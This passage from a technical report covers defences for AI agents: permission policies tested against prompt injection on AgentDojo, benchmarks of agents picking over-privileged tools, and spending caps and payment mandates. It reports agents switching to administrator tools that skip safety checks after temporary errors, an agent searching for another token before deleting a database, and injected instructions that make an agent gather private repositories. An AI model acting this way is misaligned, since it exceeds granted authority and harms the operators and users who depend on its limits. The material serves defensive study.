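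| Causal gating | Whoever describes and labels the tools | Software that hides tools | The labels and the source of each authorisation | Goes through once the tool is visible |

A forgotten bank token on the disk would let an agent bypass all of these checks except those the bank itself carries out, just as it would let an agent bypass a credential broker.

### Results on AgentDojo and other tests

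Most of these papers use AgentDojo, a test released in 2024. It simulates banking, Slack messages, travel booking and office work, with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions that contain an attack. The attacker's instructions are in material a tool returns, such as an email or a file. Researchers report the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes and the share of attacks that succeed.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with different models and settings:

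| Agent's model | Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o | Progent, initial rules never updated | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | Progent, every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | Progent, careful human reviewer | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Progent, every expansion approved | 0.5% |

Task completion with GPT-4o stayed about level. The 1.0% is encouraging because the test assumed a user who approves everything. The expansion check therefore refused nothing, and the protection came from the rules that GPT-4o wrote. Keeping the initial rules fixed let more attacks through than approving every change did, probably because most changes narrow the rules.

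A defence that only hid unnecessary tools let more attacks succeed and completed fewer tasks than Progent. Shi and colleagues explain that such a defence must allow or block a whole tool, which either lets an attack through or stops legitimate work. This supports checking each call's arguments as well as the tool it uses.

On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the tools apart without already knowing which to trust.

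Betser and colleagues report that AgenTRIM achieved the best balance of low attack success and completed tasks on AgentDojo. But they took the figures for the leading rival systems from those systems' own papers, and the tests were not identical. Shi and colleagues, for instance, left out two travel attacks that steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel, and corrected the scoring of a Slack attack by hand. A difference of one or two percentage points between systems therefore means very little.

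PAuth's tests measure something different, namely whether services recognise a wrong call, whatever caused it. Its own benchmark, AuthBench, combines AgentDojo's tasks with some new shopping tasks. The tests sent the services 634 wrong calls directly, for example with a changed amount or payee. PAuth blocked all 634, meaning that the service asks the user, who can still approve the call. It also allowed all 100 legitimate tasks when the requests were fully specified. The tests ran mainly on GPT-4.1.

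Iyer and Babu tested causal gating on their own benchmark, RiskGate, and repeated the test with seven models, including Claude Opus 4. The gating eliminated the targeted attacks on high-risk tools, and the agent still completed tasks that needed authorisation. The defence failed when they let injected text forge the authorisation.

Zhu and colleagues measured how small MiniScope's permissions were, not how many attacks it stopped. When they asked language models to choose the scopes instead, proprietary models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. Their solver also showed that six real connectors had more access than necessary.

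OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 with more capable models. In the table, Claude Sonnet 4 without protection already resisted most attacks that worked on GPT-4o, so a newer model might leave Progent less to prevent on this benchmark. It might also write better rules. Neither improvement would show how well Progent withstands attackers who adapt to it. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks, including one that told the model to allow every tool, and these raised the attack success rate only slightly.

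Like other average scores, these percentages don't measure how much damage an attack does. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* notes that a "successful attack" may be a badly drafted message or a deleted repository.

### What if the request is vague?

A user who wants an assistant to pay a bill is more likely to type "pay the plumber" than an invoice number. A policy inferred from that request could be too wide, allowing a payment to anyone who claims to be a plumber, or too narrow, blocking the assistant from opening the attachment that contains the amount. Surapani and colleagues raise this objection to PAuth, and add that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

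*Beyond OAuth* replies that ambiguity is a separate problem, since OAuth grants too much even when the request is clear. That is right, but ambiguity still determines how often the check works without asking the user. In PAuth's tests with AgentDojo's original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks went through and 29 led to a question for the user. Rewriting those 29 removed the questions. For example, a request to add a colleague to "the necessary channels" became one that named two channels.

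Somebody has to supply those details. If the assistant adds Northgate's account number after reading the mailbox, the stranger may have influenced which number it used, and the woman has to notice in the highlighted text if the number is wrong. She could look up the number herself, but then she would be doing much of the assistant's job.

Fail-safe defaults limit the harm from a bad translation. If the bank's model mistranslates the request, the resulting rule will probably block the right payment rather than allow one to the stranger, because it is unlikely to match the stranger's account number by chance. This argument is weaker for a rule that allows any recipient, as Progent's rules can.

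The papers measure the burden on users in different ways:

| Design | How often it needs the user | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 6% of rule changes | AgentDojo |
| MiniScope | 18–60%, depending on the type of user | Three simulated months of Gmail use |
| PAuth | 29 of 100 tasks as originally worded, none when fully specified | AuthBench |

These rates can't be ranked, since one task may involve several rule changes, and none comes from people using an agent for their own work. Shi and colleagues say that many AgentDojo tasks state their goals clearly, which makes a policy easier to infer than from a request like "pay the plumber". Zhu and colleagues used language models to write their requests because they had no real ones.

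How users answer PAuth's questions matters as much as how many it asks. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If PAuth's users refused wrong calls at the same rate, about 548 of the 634 "blocked" calls would go through. They might well do better, because PAuth asks about a specific amount and payee instead of a line of code. But questions on 29 of every 100 tasks could still cause approval fatigue.

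Delay matters less for a payment, but it adds up for an agent that makes hundreds of calls. MiniScope adds 1–7% to the running time. AgenTRIM takes about 1.85 times as long as an unprotected agent, and in its paper's comparison, CaMeL and another defence, AgentArmor, take three to nine times as long. PAuth's main cost is the translation, which came to between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task, and every service involved has to pay it.

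For regular payees, a list of trusted accounts avoids most of these difficulties. The woman can type "pay the plumber", and a fixed rule limits the transfer to accounts she has approved before. The assistant might still pay the wrong plumber or the wrong amount, but it can't pay the stranger, whose account isn't on the list. A new plumber's account wouldn't be on the list either, so she would have to check the account number herself the first time.

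## Do agents choose the least powerful tool that suffices?

A rule that names the payee and the amount leaves an agent little choice. Most permissions are looser and let the agent do the same task in several ways. Suppose a company's personnel agent has to change one employee's manager. It could submit the standard form, which notifies the people concerned and leaves an audit log, or it could write directly to the employee database with an administrator's tool. The operator has authorised both, because the agent needs the database for other work. The permission checks allow either action, so the choice depends on the model's disposition, its tendency to choose one kind of action over another.

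### How ToolPrivBench tests the choice

The personnel task comes from ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios that Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each scenario gives the agent a request and six tools, three weaker and three stronger, any of which can complete the task alone. Two language models had to agree that each tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded scenarios where a weaker tool was not. The stronger tools exceed what the task needs in one of five ways: they use an administrator's authority, affect more people or systems, make a lasting change where a temporary one would do, skip a safety check, or expose more data.

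The agent has five turns. Its first call to each weaker tool returns a temporary error, such as "service unavailable", and the second succeeds. The stronger tools work the first time. An agent can therefore always finish in two turns by calling the same weaker tool twice.

The over-privileged use rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent calls a stronger tool within those five turns while a weaker one that would do the job is still available. In symbols, let p(t) be the privilege of tool t, and let U be the set of sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out. Choosing tool h is over-privileged if

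p(t) < p(h) for some t in U.

Yang and colleagues count a weaker tool as ruled out once the agent has tried it, even though a retry would work, and this choice matters a good deal.

### What the models did

Yang and colleagues tested eleven models, and six had rates above 30%. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, reached 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

The temporary errors caused much of this. In one scenario, Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a biology course. The standard enrolment tool returned an error with an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying, the model immediately switched to an administrator's tool that skipped the enrolment rules.

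Even GPT-5.2 became more likely to choose a stronger tool as errors accumulated. It did so at the outset in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Because fewer scenarios remained at each stage, the likelihood rose faster than the counts, from 0.9% at the outset to at least 2.4% after one weaker tool and at least 6.7% after two.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models and included a version without errors. Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 56.6% of scenarios with errors, but in only 8.1% without them. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 63.4% and 6.1%. The researchers did not run the error-free version on the five biggest models.

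The models were also more likely to skip a safety check than to affect more people. Qwen3.5-397B skipped a check in 45.7% of the relevant scenarios and affected more people in 13.1%. This is roughly what one would expect from an agent trying to get round an obstacle, since a tool that bypasses the normal process may also bypass whatever is broken in it.

### What the rate leaves out

Suppose an agent tries each weaker tool once, gets three errors and then uses a stronger tool. The benchmark doesn't count this as over-privileged, although any retry would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues call it delayed escalation and counted it separately. The table shows six of their eight models, without any special instructions:

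| Model | Rate in the original test | Rate in the rerun | Used a stronger tool at any point | Finished with weaker tools only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

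Kimi K2.5 looks fairly restrained by the benchmark's measure, yet it eventually used a stronger tool in seven out of eight scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate partly because it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each weaker tool once, reported the errors and stopped. Many operators would prefer that to an administrator's override, but would also like the agent to try again.

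Individual models' rates were not very stable across the two tests. DeepSeek's fell by 13 points, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 55.9% to 12.9%. In the rerun, Llama often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist. The tests differed in tool order and model hosting, and each ran every scenario once, so small differences between models mean little.

The simulation is also simpler than real work. Its stronger tools never fail or break anything, whereas an administrator's override in a real company might do both. Real tasks often need several tools together, and there may be no single least powerful choice. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* finds that the smallest sufficient set of permissions is not unique for about 30–33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office data, and for 3.2% of Google tasks. The alternative sets always allow different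 operations.

### Newer models

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) tested ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on email, online shopping and file management. It concerns skills, which are written instructions for a type of task that also state what the agent may do. In one test, the model had to pick the narrowest sufficient skill from a list of 20. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 52.7% for GPT-5.4. In the other, the model received a skill and had to choose tools that stayed within it. Failure rates there ranged from 45.2% to 66.6%.

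No tool returned an error in these tests. The models failed mostly when a request was vague or a broad tool was convenient. They picked the wrong skill in 3.3–16.7% of cases when the request made clear what authority the task needed, and in 75.3–87.3% when its wording suggested a wider scope than the task needed.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most restrained model on ToolPrivBench, chose over-privileged tools in 56.0% of the FORTIS tool tests. How FORTIS works may explain part of the gap between the two benchmarks. It counts any tool outside its reference set as over-privileged, which could include an extra read-only tool, and the models chose tools without running them. Even so, a model's restraint on one test may not carry over to another.

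Better models may not help either. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in all eight of the benchmark's settings, although Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in most of them. Since the models were given each skill's limits, Li and colleagues conclude that a model treats a written limit as advice, and that software outside the model has to enforce it.

### Refusals, instructions and labels

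Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, and one might hope that such a model would also avoid needlessly powerful tools. Yang and colleagues checked this with AgentAlign, a method for training agents to refuse harmful tasks:

| Model | Harmfulness score, before and after | Over-privileged use, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 67.4% → 10.5% | 68.8% → 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9% → 6.7% | 50.4% → 60.7% |

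The training worked well for its intended purpose but did not reliably help with tool choice. This isn't very surprising, because learning to judge requests does not by itself teach a model to compare ways of carrying them out. A model has no reason to refuse a request to enrol a student in a biology course, for example, but it still has to choose which tool to use.

Telling the agent to follow least privilege helps more. Yang and colleagues instructed the agent to use the minimum necessary permissions and, after an error, to retry at the same permission level before moving to a higher one. They found that this instruction became less effective as errors accumulated.

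Parkinson and colleagues tried the same instruction and also labels on the tools. A label gives the type of access and a cost out of 10, such as "administer, cost 8/10". Nothing enforces it. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most, were:

| What the agent received | Over-privileged use | Used a stronger tool at any point | Finished with weaker tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
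| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| The instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the rate of over-privileged tool use, but mostly by delaying the stronger tool until the agent had tried all the weaker ones. Adding the instruction made the agent much more likely to retry. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished more tasks with weaker tools when given the instruction alone than when given both. Labels with an irrelevant number, the tool's typical response time, did not lower the rate for any model, so the reduction seems to come from the information about privilege.

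These labels were unusually good because their costs separated the weaker tools from the stronger ones in every scenario. In a smaller test on two Qwen3 models, the labels kept most of their benefit when 30% of the costs were random. This suggests that labels can contain some honest mistakes and still help, but also that a model will follow a wrong label. Anyone who can edit a tool's description could give a dangerous tool a low cost.

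### Training for least privilege

Yang and colleagues also trained three small models specifically to prefer weaker tools. The models first imitated about 2,000 example runs and then practised on new scenarios, earning a reward for each attempt:

- 1 for finishing with weaker tools only
- 0.3 for using a stronger tool after trying all the weaker ones
- −1 for using a stronger tool before that
- 0.1 for anything else

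There were also small adjustments for length and efficiency. Qwen3-8B's over-privileged use rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and two 4-billion-parameter models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%. Scores on general tests stayed largely the same.

The reward has the same gap as the benchmark's measure, because an agent earns more by escalating after three errors than by stopping to report them. The practice scenarios also followed the benchmark's pattern, in which a weaker tool fails once and then works, so the models may have learned that pattern as well as a general preference for less powerful tools.

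Another training study suggests that such preferences generalize little beyond the training environment. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,500 tasks that used a command line or MCP tools. In the best of three training runs, the model finished 98.5% of attempts on 500 new tasks in the same environment without exceeding the authority the task needed, up from 64.4%. But its over-privileged use rate on ToolPrivBench barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%.

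Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench's, and the rate fell to 38.1%. Adding a least-privilege instruction lowered it to 26.7%. An operator can probably train an agent to be restrained in situations that the training tasks anticipate. Tu and Tu recommend keeping permission checks and sandboxes around the trained model.

### Access that grows during a task

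An agent that starts with little access has fewer chances to choose a more powerful tool than it needs. Under just-in-time access, it receives a permission when a task needs it and loses it soon afterwards. Companies already buy software that does this for human administrators, granting them a powerful role for a limited period, either automatically or after someone approves.

A permission can end when a piece of work ends, rather than at a set time. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes PORTICO, which controls a coding agent's access according to a contract that someone must write for the task. If the agent needs a file outside its normal area and the contract allows it, PORTICO grants access for that episode of work. When the episode closes, PORTICO removes the permission from the tools the model can see and refuses any later attempt to use it.

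Another approach makes users spend tokens or part of a budget to get access. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed risk tokens for intelligence staff. One token would represent the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on screen for a day. Some later designs let employees trade such tokens, while others deducted each use of a permission from a periodic budget. The designers of one budget scheme wondered whether people would spend whatever was left before it expired. They also relied on employees' wish to avoid an audit, which an agent doesn't share.

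Parkinson and colleagues adapt these ideas to agents in a separate proposal, elastic least privilege. The agent always has a small baseline of permissions and can request more within an envelope that its owner sets in advance. The organisation's security team sets a ceiling that rules out certain operations and combinations altogether. These include the combination that Meta's "Rule of Two" says an agent should not have in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change things. Each extra permission is a lease that drains a budget for as long as the agent holds it. The budget refills steadily, but if it runs out, the software that issues the credentials withdraws all the extra access.

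The model sees what each tool would cost and what its unused access is costing, and it can return a permission early. The cost per minute is

cost = s × the sum of (h × w) over all extra permissions.

Here w is the power of a permission, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The multiplier h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s is 1.5 if the session has one of the three Rule of Two properties and 3 if it has two. The ceiling blocks the third.

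### The cost of fixing a build

Parkinson and colleagues use an invented example of an agent fixing a failing build to show how these costs add up. The agent has already read public issues, which count as untrusted input, so the multiplier s starts at 1.5. Reading the code costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute, or 9 units for six minutes.

The agent then requests write access. Writing to a public repository can send information out, so s rises to 3. The recent request for read access raises h for the new permission to about 1.22. The cost is now 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. The agent finishes after six minutes and returns both permissions. It has spent another 84 units, for a total of 93.

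If the agent had requested both permissions at the start and kept them for the full 20-minute lease, the total would have been 240 units, at 12 units a minute. If it had requested both at the start but returned them after the same 12 minutes, the total would have been 144. Most of the saving therefore comes from returning access early, which saves 96 units, while waiting to request write access saves 51.

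### What the budget guarantees

The budget limits how much extra power an agent can hold, and for how long, whatever the model does. Let e(t) be the total power of its extra permissions at time t. Let b be the budget at the start of a period of T minutes, r the refill per minute, and D any additional budget the owner approves during the period.

The agent can spend only what was in the budget at the start plus what arrives, which is at most b + rT + D. Because s and h are never below 1, it spends at least e(t) every minute. Adding up over the period gives

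∫ e(t) dt ≤ b + rT + D.

In the example, the budget starts at no more than 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. Over an hour without approved additions, the bound is 600 + 300 = 900 units. That would cover write access to at most five repositories for the whole hour (5 × 3 × 60 = 900), and the multipliers would reduce that number further. The agent may slightly exceed the bound while a revocation takes effect.

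The bound limits only access, not the harm an agent can do with it. At 9 units a minute for administrator access, the nine seconds it took to delete PocketOS's database would have used about 1.4 units before the multipliers. The example's ceiling forbids deletion outright, which offers far more protection than any rate.

During an attack in the same simulation, an injected instruction makes the agent request read access to one private repository after another so that it can publish their code. The charge against its budget rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and the budget can't cover a ninth repository. The agent's owner receives one request covering 22 repositories, which looks odd for a task that was supposed to summarise some issues. When the budget runs out, the agent has held eight repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each. The ceiling prevents publication by refusing the pull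 request, and would refuse it even after the agent had returned its access, because private data has already entered the session.

That memory also interferes with legitimate work, such as moving a piece of private code into a public project, which would need a special exception. An attacker could use up the budget to stop the agent from working. As with a credential broker, the guarantees hold only if every request goes through the issuer.

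How agents would respond to the prices is only partly known. The labelling experiment shows that a visible cost can change which tool a model tries first, but those costs were fixed numbers that did not draw on a budget. Nobody has yet reported whether an agent would return access early to save units or do the task less thoroughly instead.

### What disposition can add to enforcement

On ToolPrivBench, an operator could reduce over-privileged use to zero by removing the stronger tools, since every task can be done without them. The agent's own preferences matter when the operator can't remove those tools, as with the personnel agent that needs the database for other work. An agent that prefers weaker tools will use its broad access less often and request extra access less often, so people will have fewer prompts to approve and less approval fatigue.

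But a preference doesn't lower the worst-case loss, because the permission is still there. With both labels and the instruction, GPT-5.2 made no over-privileged choices in 544 scenarios. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.55%, or 5,500 cases in a million tasks. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who writes instructions specifically to change the agent's preference.

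The PocketOS agent behaved much like the models in these tests, looking for another token when it could have stopped and reported the error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually did stop on ToolPrivBench, but the PocketOS agent ran Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the same family.

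## How do spending caps, transaction limits and rate limits work?

An agent that tends to choose weaker tools can still make every payment its credential allows. A spending cap limits how much money the agent can commit in one transaction or over a period. A rate limit restricts the number or value of its actions per unit of time. Both work regardless of what the model tries to do, provided that software outside the model enforces them.

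### What each cap misses

Suppose the woman with the accountant lets her assistant buy office supplies and caps each transaction at 50 dollars. The assistant can't buy a 900-dollar chair, but it can buy pens over and over. If a fault made it place 1,000 orders an hour at the full 50 dollars, she would lose 50,000 dollars an hour. Other caps have gaps of their own:

| Cap | Example | What it misses by itself |
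|---|---|---|
| Per transaction | 50 dollars a payment | The number of payments |
| Per period | 200 dollars a day | One bad payment that uses up the whole day's allowance |
| Per payee | 100 dollars a week to each shop | New shops: 30 of them could receive 3,000 dollars |
| Per task | 80 dollars for one order of supplies | New tasks, each with another 80 dollars |
| Number of payments | 5 a day | The size of each payment |

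A daily cap also has a weakness when it resets at midnight. The assistant could spend its full 200 dollars at 11:59 p.m. and another 200 two minutes later.

Under per-payee caps, each new payee brings a new budget. Dakota, a payments company, therefore requires anyone who adds a payee to an agent's list to also set a ceiling on either the total amount or the total number of the agent's payments. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding one, because the new payee's budget is unspent. With per-task caps, only the user or trusted software should be able to open a task's budget, because an agent that can declare a new task can give itself another 80 dollars.

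Even a sensible combination of caps can allow large total spending if nobody ends the agent's permission. At 200 dollars a day, a forgotten permission allows 73,000 dollars a year. Jordan Mauriello of the IT company SHI argues in IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* that banks should make agents' permissions expire automatically, instead of relying on users to close them.

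### The token bucket

A token bucket limits spending over any period, with no fixed reset time such as midnight. (A "token" here is a unit of allowance, not a credential.) The bucket holds at most b dollars of allowance and refills at r dollars an hour until it is full. Each payment subtracts its amount from the bucket, and a payment larger than the remaining allowance has to wait.

The limit over t hours has the same form as the one on Parkinson and colleagues' access budget:

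spending ≤ b + rt.

If a token bucket holds up to 200 dollars and refills at 50 dollars an hour, the agent can spend at most 200 dollars at once and 200 + 50 × 24 = 1,400 dollars in 24 hours. A plain cap of 1,400 dollars per calendar day would let it spend all of that in the first minute, or 2,800 dollars in a few minutes around midnight.

The bucket also blocks a legitimate payment of 250 dollars, however long the agent waits. It limits how fast money can be lost more than how much can be lost in total. The same settings allow 36,200 dollars of spending over 30 days, so the worst case still depends on how soon somebody stops the agent.

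### Setting limits for a refund agent

The refund agent from the earlier example could pay 200 dollars per refund, with no limit on the number of refunds. Suppose the company decides, again with invented figures, that it can tolerate losing 4,000 dollars to a fault before anyone notices. An employee reviews the refunds every weekday morning. A fault that begins just after Friday's review could therefore run for 72 hours, and the company needs

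b + 72r ≤ 4,000.

Ordinary refunds come to about 900 dollars a day, or 37.50 dollars an hour. A refill of 50 dollars an hour covers them with some room to spare, and leaves 400 dollars for the capacity. The full set of limits might be:

| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Per refund | The price the customer paid, up to 200 dollars |
| Per order | No more than the order's price in total |
| Payee | Only the card that paid for the order |
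| All refunds | A bucket of 400 dollars, refilled at 50 dollars an hour |
| Expiry | 72 hours after the last review |
| When a refund exceeds what is left | Hold it for an employee and tell the customer about the delay |

The expiry stops the agent if the employee is ill on Monday and nobody checks the refunds. Without it, the 72 hours would only be an assumption about when somebody will look. The calculation still assumes that the employee recognises a fault when the refunds show one. The payee limit keeps an attacker from sending money to an arbitrary account, though a dishonest customer could still talk the agent into refunding goods they mean to keep.

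In the earlier example, a fault that repeated a 200-dollar refund every second for eight hours cost 5.76 million dollars. Under these limits, it would cost at most 400 + 8 × 50 = 800 dollars.

This protection sometimes delays refunds the company owes. Suppose a batch of kettles is faulty, and 40 customers ask for 35 dollars each over four hours. The bucket can release at most 600 dollars in that time, which is enough to refund 17 of them. The other 23 have to wait for an employee, as does anyone who returns a different product that afternoon.

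*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured this trade-off in a simulation of agents that buy supplies for a company. A sudden price alert prompts many of them to try to buy at once. With a budget equal to the loss the company would tolerate, every routine purchase before the alert went through, but only 14% of the rush did. Routine purchases after the rush had to wait for the budget to refill. Doubling the budget let more of the rush through, but losses exceeded the tolerated amount in up to 33% of runs.

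The refund company could raise its bucket's capacity to 1,200 dollars, which would pay all 40 kettle customers. The worst case over a weekend would then be 1,200 + 72 × 50 = 4,800 dollars, more than the company will tolerate. If somebody also reviewed refunds on weekends and the expiry fell to 24 hours, the worst case would be 1,200 + 24 × 50 = 2,400 dollars. Adding weekend reviews would let the company reduce both the delays and the possible loss, which it can't do by changing the capacity alone.

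The company also has to choose between hard and soft limits. A hard limit blocks the payment, while a soft limit lets it through with a warning or lets a person override the block. In Mohammadi's simulation, letting an authority approve a limited number of extra purchases brought purchases after the rush back to 93% of normal and added 75,000 dollars of exposure that somebody had knowingly accepted. Limiting the number of approvals is important because held refunds can cause approval fatigue too.

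### Reserve the money before the payment

Suppose the assistant has 100 dollars left in its budget and sends two 80-dollar orders at the same moment. If the software checks the balance, pays and only then updates the balance, both orders may pass the check before either payment is deducted, letting the assistant spend 160 dollars.

Hotels avoid a similar problem by placing a hold on a guest's card at check-in, before they know the final bill. A binding cap works in the same order:

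1. Before paying, the agent's software asks a ledger to reserve the largest amount the payment could cost.
2. The ledger adds up the money already spent, the money already reserved and the new amount. If the sum is within the cap, it records the reservation. Otherwise it refuses. No other request can come between the check and the record.
3. The software makes the payment.
4. If the payment succeeds, the ledger confirms the actual cost and releases the rest. If it fails, the ledger cancels the reservation.

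In the example, the first order to reach the ledger reserves 80 dollars, and the other fails because only 20 are left.

If the connection drops halfway through step 3, the software can't tell whether the bank paid. The ledger should keep the reservation until the bank's records show whether it did. This ties up some money for a while, but it is safer than cancelling the reservation, which would free money that may already be gone. Any retry should use the same reference number so that the bank doesn't pay twice. Scheduled payments also need a reservation. Dakota counts them against the month in which they fall due, so that an agent can't promise the same money to two suppliers.

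An alert is much weaker because it comes after the payment. Mohammadi tested a circuit breaker that halted all buying once observed losses reached the company's tolerance. With instant data, final losses were 1.03 times the tolerance. When the data was delayed by the length of the whole buying rush, they were 2.2 times the tolerance, because almost all the buying had already happened. Mohammadi writes that a budget an agent can spend twice monitors spending but doesn't control it.

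The bookkeeping is fast. In Mohammadi's test, reserving and confirming took a median of 2.6 microseconds on one machine, in memory, with nothing saved to disk. A real ledger takes longer because it has to survive a crash and may have to coordinate several machines, but the extra time would rarely be noticeable beside a card payment or a call to a language model.

### Model and cloud bills

An agent can also waste money simply by running. Model providers charge for the text a model reads and writes, measured in tokens (here meaning short pieces of text). Many agents resend the history of their task with every call, so each call costs more than the last. Suppose that each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history and that reading costs 3 dollars per million tokens. After n steps, the model has read

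2,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens.

At that rate, 50 steps cost about $8 and 500 steps cost about $750. Providers' discounts for repeated text would reduce both figures, but an agent that retries a failing test all night could still cost far more than its operator would guess from the step count. A cap in dollars is therefore safer than a cap on steps.

Before a call, the software can reserve the most it could cost, because it can count the tokens it sends and limit the length of the reply. The exact cost isn't known until the reply is complete. For example, sending 100,000 tokens at 3 dollars per million costs 30 cents, and a reply of up to 10,000 tokens at 15 dollars per million adds at most 15 cents, so the software reserves 45 cents. If the reply is only 2,000 tokens long, the software records a charge of 33 cents in the ledger and releases the other 12.

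Spending on cloud servers is harder to cap because they keep costing money after the request that started them. An agent that starts ten servers at 30 dollars an hour each costs its operator 300 dollars an hour. If the billing data arrive eight hours late, the operator has spent 2,400 dollars before seeing the first charge, and an alert sent at three in the morning may go unread until somebody wakes up.

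To make the cap binding, the software could reserve two hours of server time, or 600 dollars, and shut the servers down at the end unless somebody extends the reservation. This suits an experiment much better than a live shop, where shutting down the server that takes customers' orders could cost more than the bill. An operator might reasonably put a hard limit on the experiment and only an alert on the shop. The agent must also have no cloud credential of its own, or it could start servers without going through the ledger.

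### How payment systems encode a user's limits

Payment companies are building caps into the credentials that agents pay with. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed digital statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to use them. If the user is present, she sees the final order and approves it. If she will be away, she approves an open mandate listing her limits, and the agent later signs a specific order with its own key. In both cases, she approves on a screen that no language model controls.

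Suppose the woman wants her assistant to reorder coffee every month. Under AP2's *Payment Mandate*, she could limit it to one named shop, 40 dollars per payment, one payment a month, and a total of 12 payments and 400 dollars. The company that supplies the payment credential and the card network, if there is one, must each check every payment against these limits in ordinary code. The shop separately checks the order. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires a checker that doesn't recognise a limit to treat the payment as failing it, which is a fail-safe default.

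Checking the 40-dollar limit requires only the payment itself, but checking the 400-dollar limit requires a record of every earlier payment. Farigate's product for checking mandates records budgets and limits on repetition but doesn't yet enforce them across payments, according to its documentation, *What your agent platform must present*. If two companies can supply credentials under the same mandate, each would presumably also need to know what the other has approved.

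The specification is also unclear about units. It defines the per-payment maximum as a whole number of cents, but its example is "100.50", and it gives no unit for the total budget. A checker that treated cents as dollars, or dollars as cents, would apply a limit 100 times too high or too low.

Stripe's shared payment token is simpler. Each token works for one seller, up to a maximum amount, until it expires or the agent revokes it, according to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*. Stripe rejects a payment that exceeds the limit, according to *Shared payment tokens* by the billing company Lago. The agent's side creates the token and sets the maximum to the order's total, so the limit protects the buyer from a seller who overcharges but does little to protect against an agent that orders the wrong thing. An assistant that mistakenly ordered the 900-dollar chair would create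 a valid 900-dollar token. Each token also limits only the money taken through it, so 100 tokens of 50 dollars allow 5,000 dollars of spending unless other software limits the total.

Visa lets users of AI shopping agents preset dollar limits, types of merchant or requests for approval, which load directly into its card network, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. Visa issues a token for the specific agent and has the user authenticate the purchase instruction with a passkey, the same login method that phones use. One sample request in Cybersource's *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide*, which covers Visa's system, is to buy a list of school supplies for under 100 dollars in total. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that Mastercard's agent tokens also carry the user's limits on purchase amounts.

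A limit in the network still works when the agent's own software is faulty, because every payment made with the token has to pass through the network. But the limit doesn't apply to ordinary card numbers, which Mint reports some people give to their agents. JPMorgan Chase has been blocking purchases made this way, while executives at other large banks think they are difficult or impossible to spot. Stripe's wallet can instead create a virtual card that works once, for exactly the purchase amount, and then charge the user's real card. Merchants have complained about the higher fees on these virtual cards.

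With x402, a website answers an agent's request with a standard code meaning "payment required", and the agent pays and repeats the request. The payment is often in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. Since no card network checks these payments, the cap has to be in the wallet or the operator's software. Bernstein's *Verifiable spending mandates* describes a design in which the operator signs a list of permitted tool calls, a spending cap for the task and an optional expiry date. A cap on total spending is especially important with x402 because single payments can be tiny. At one cent each, 100,000 requests cost 1,000 dollars, and no sensible limit per transaction would stop them.

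| System | Who sets the limit | Who enforces it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
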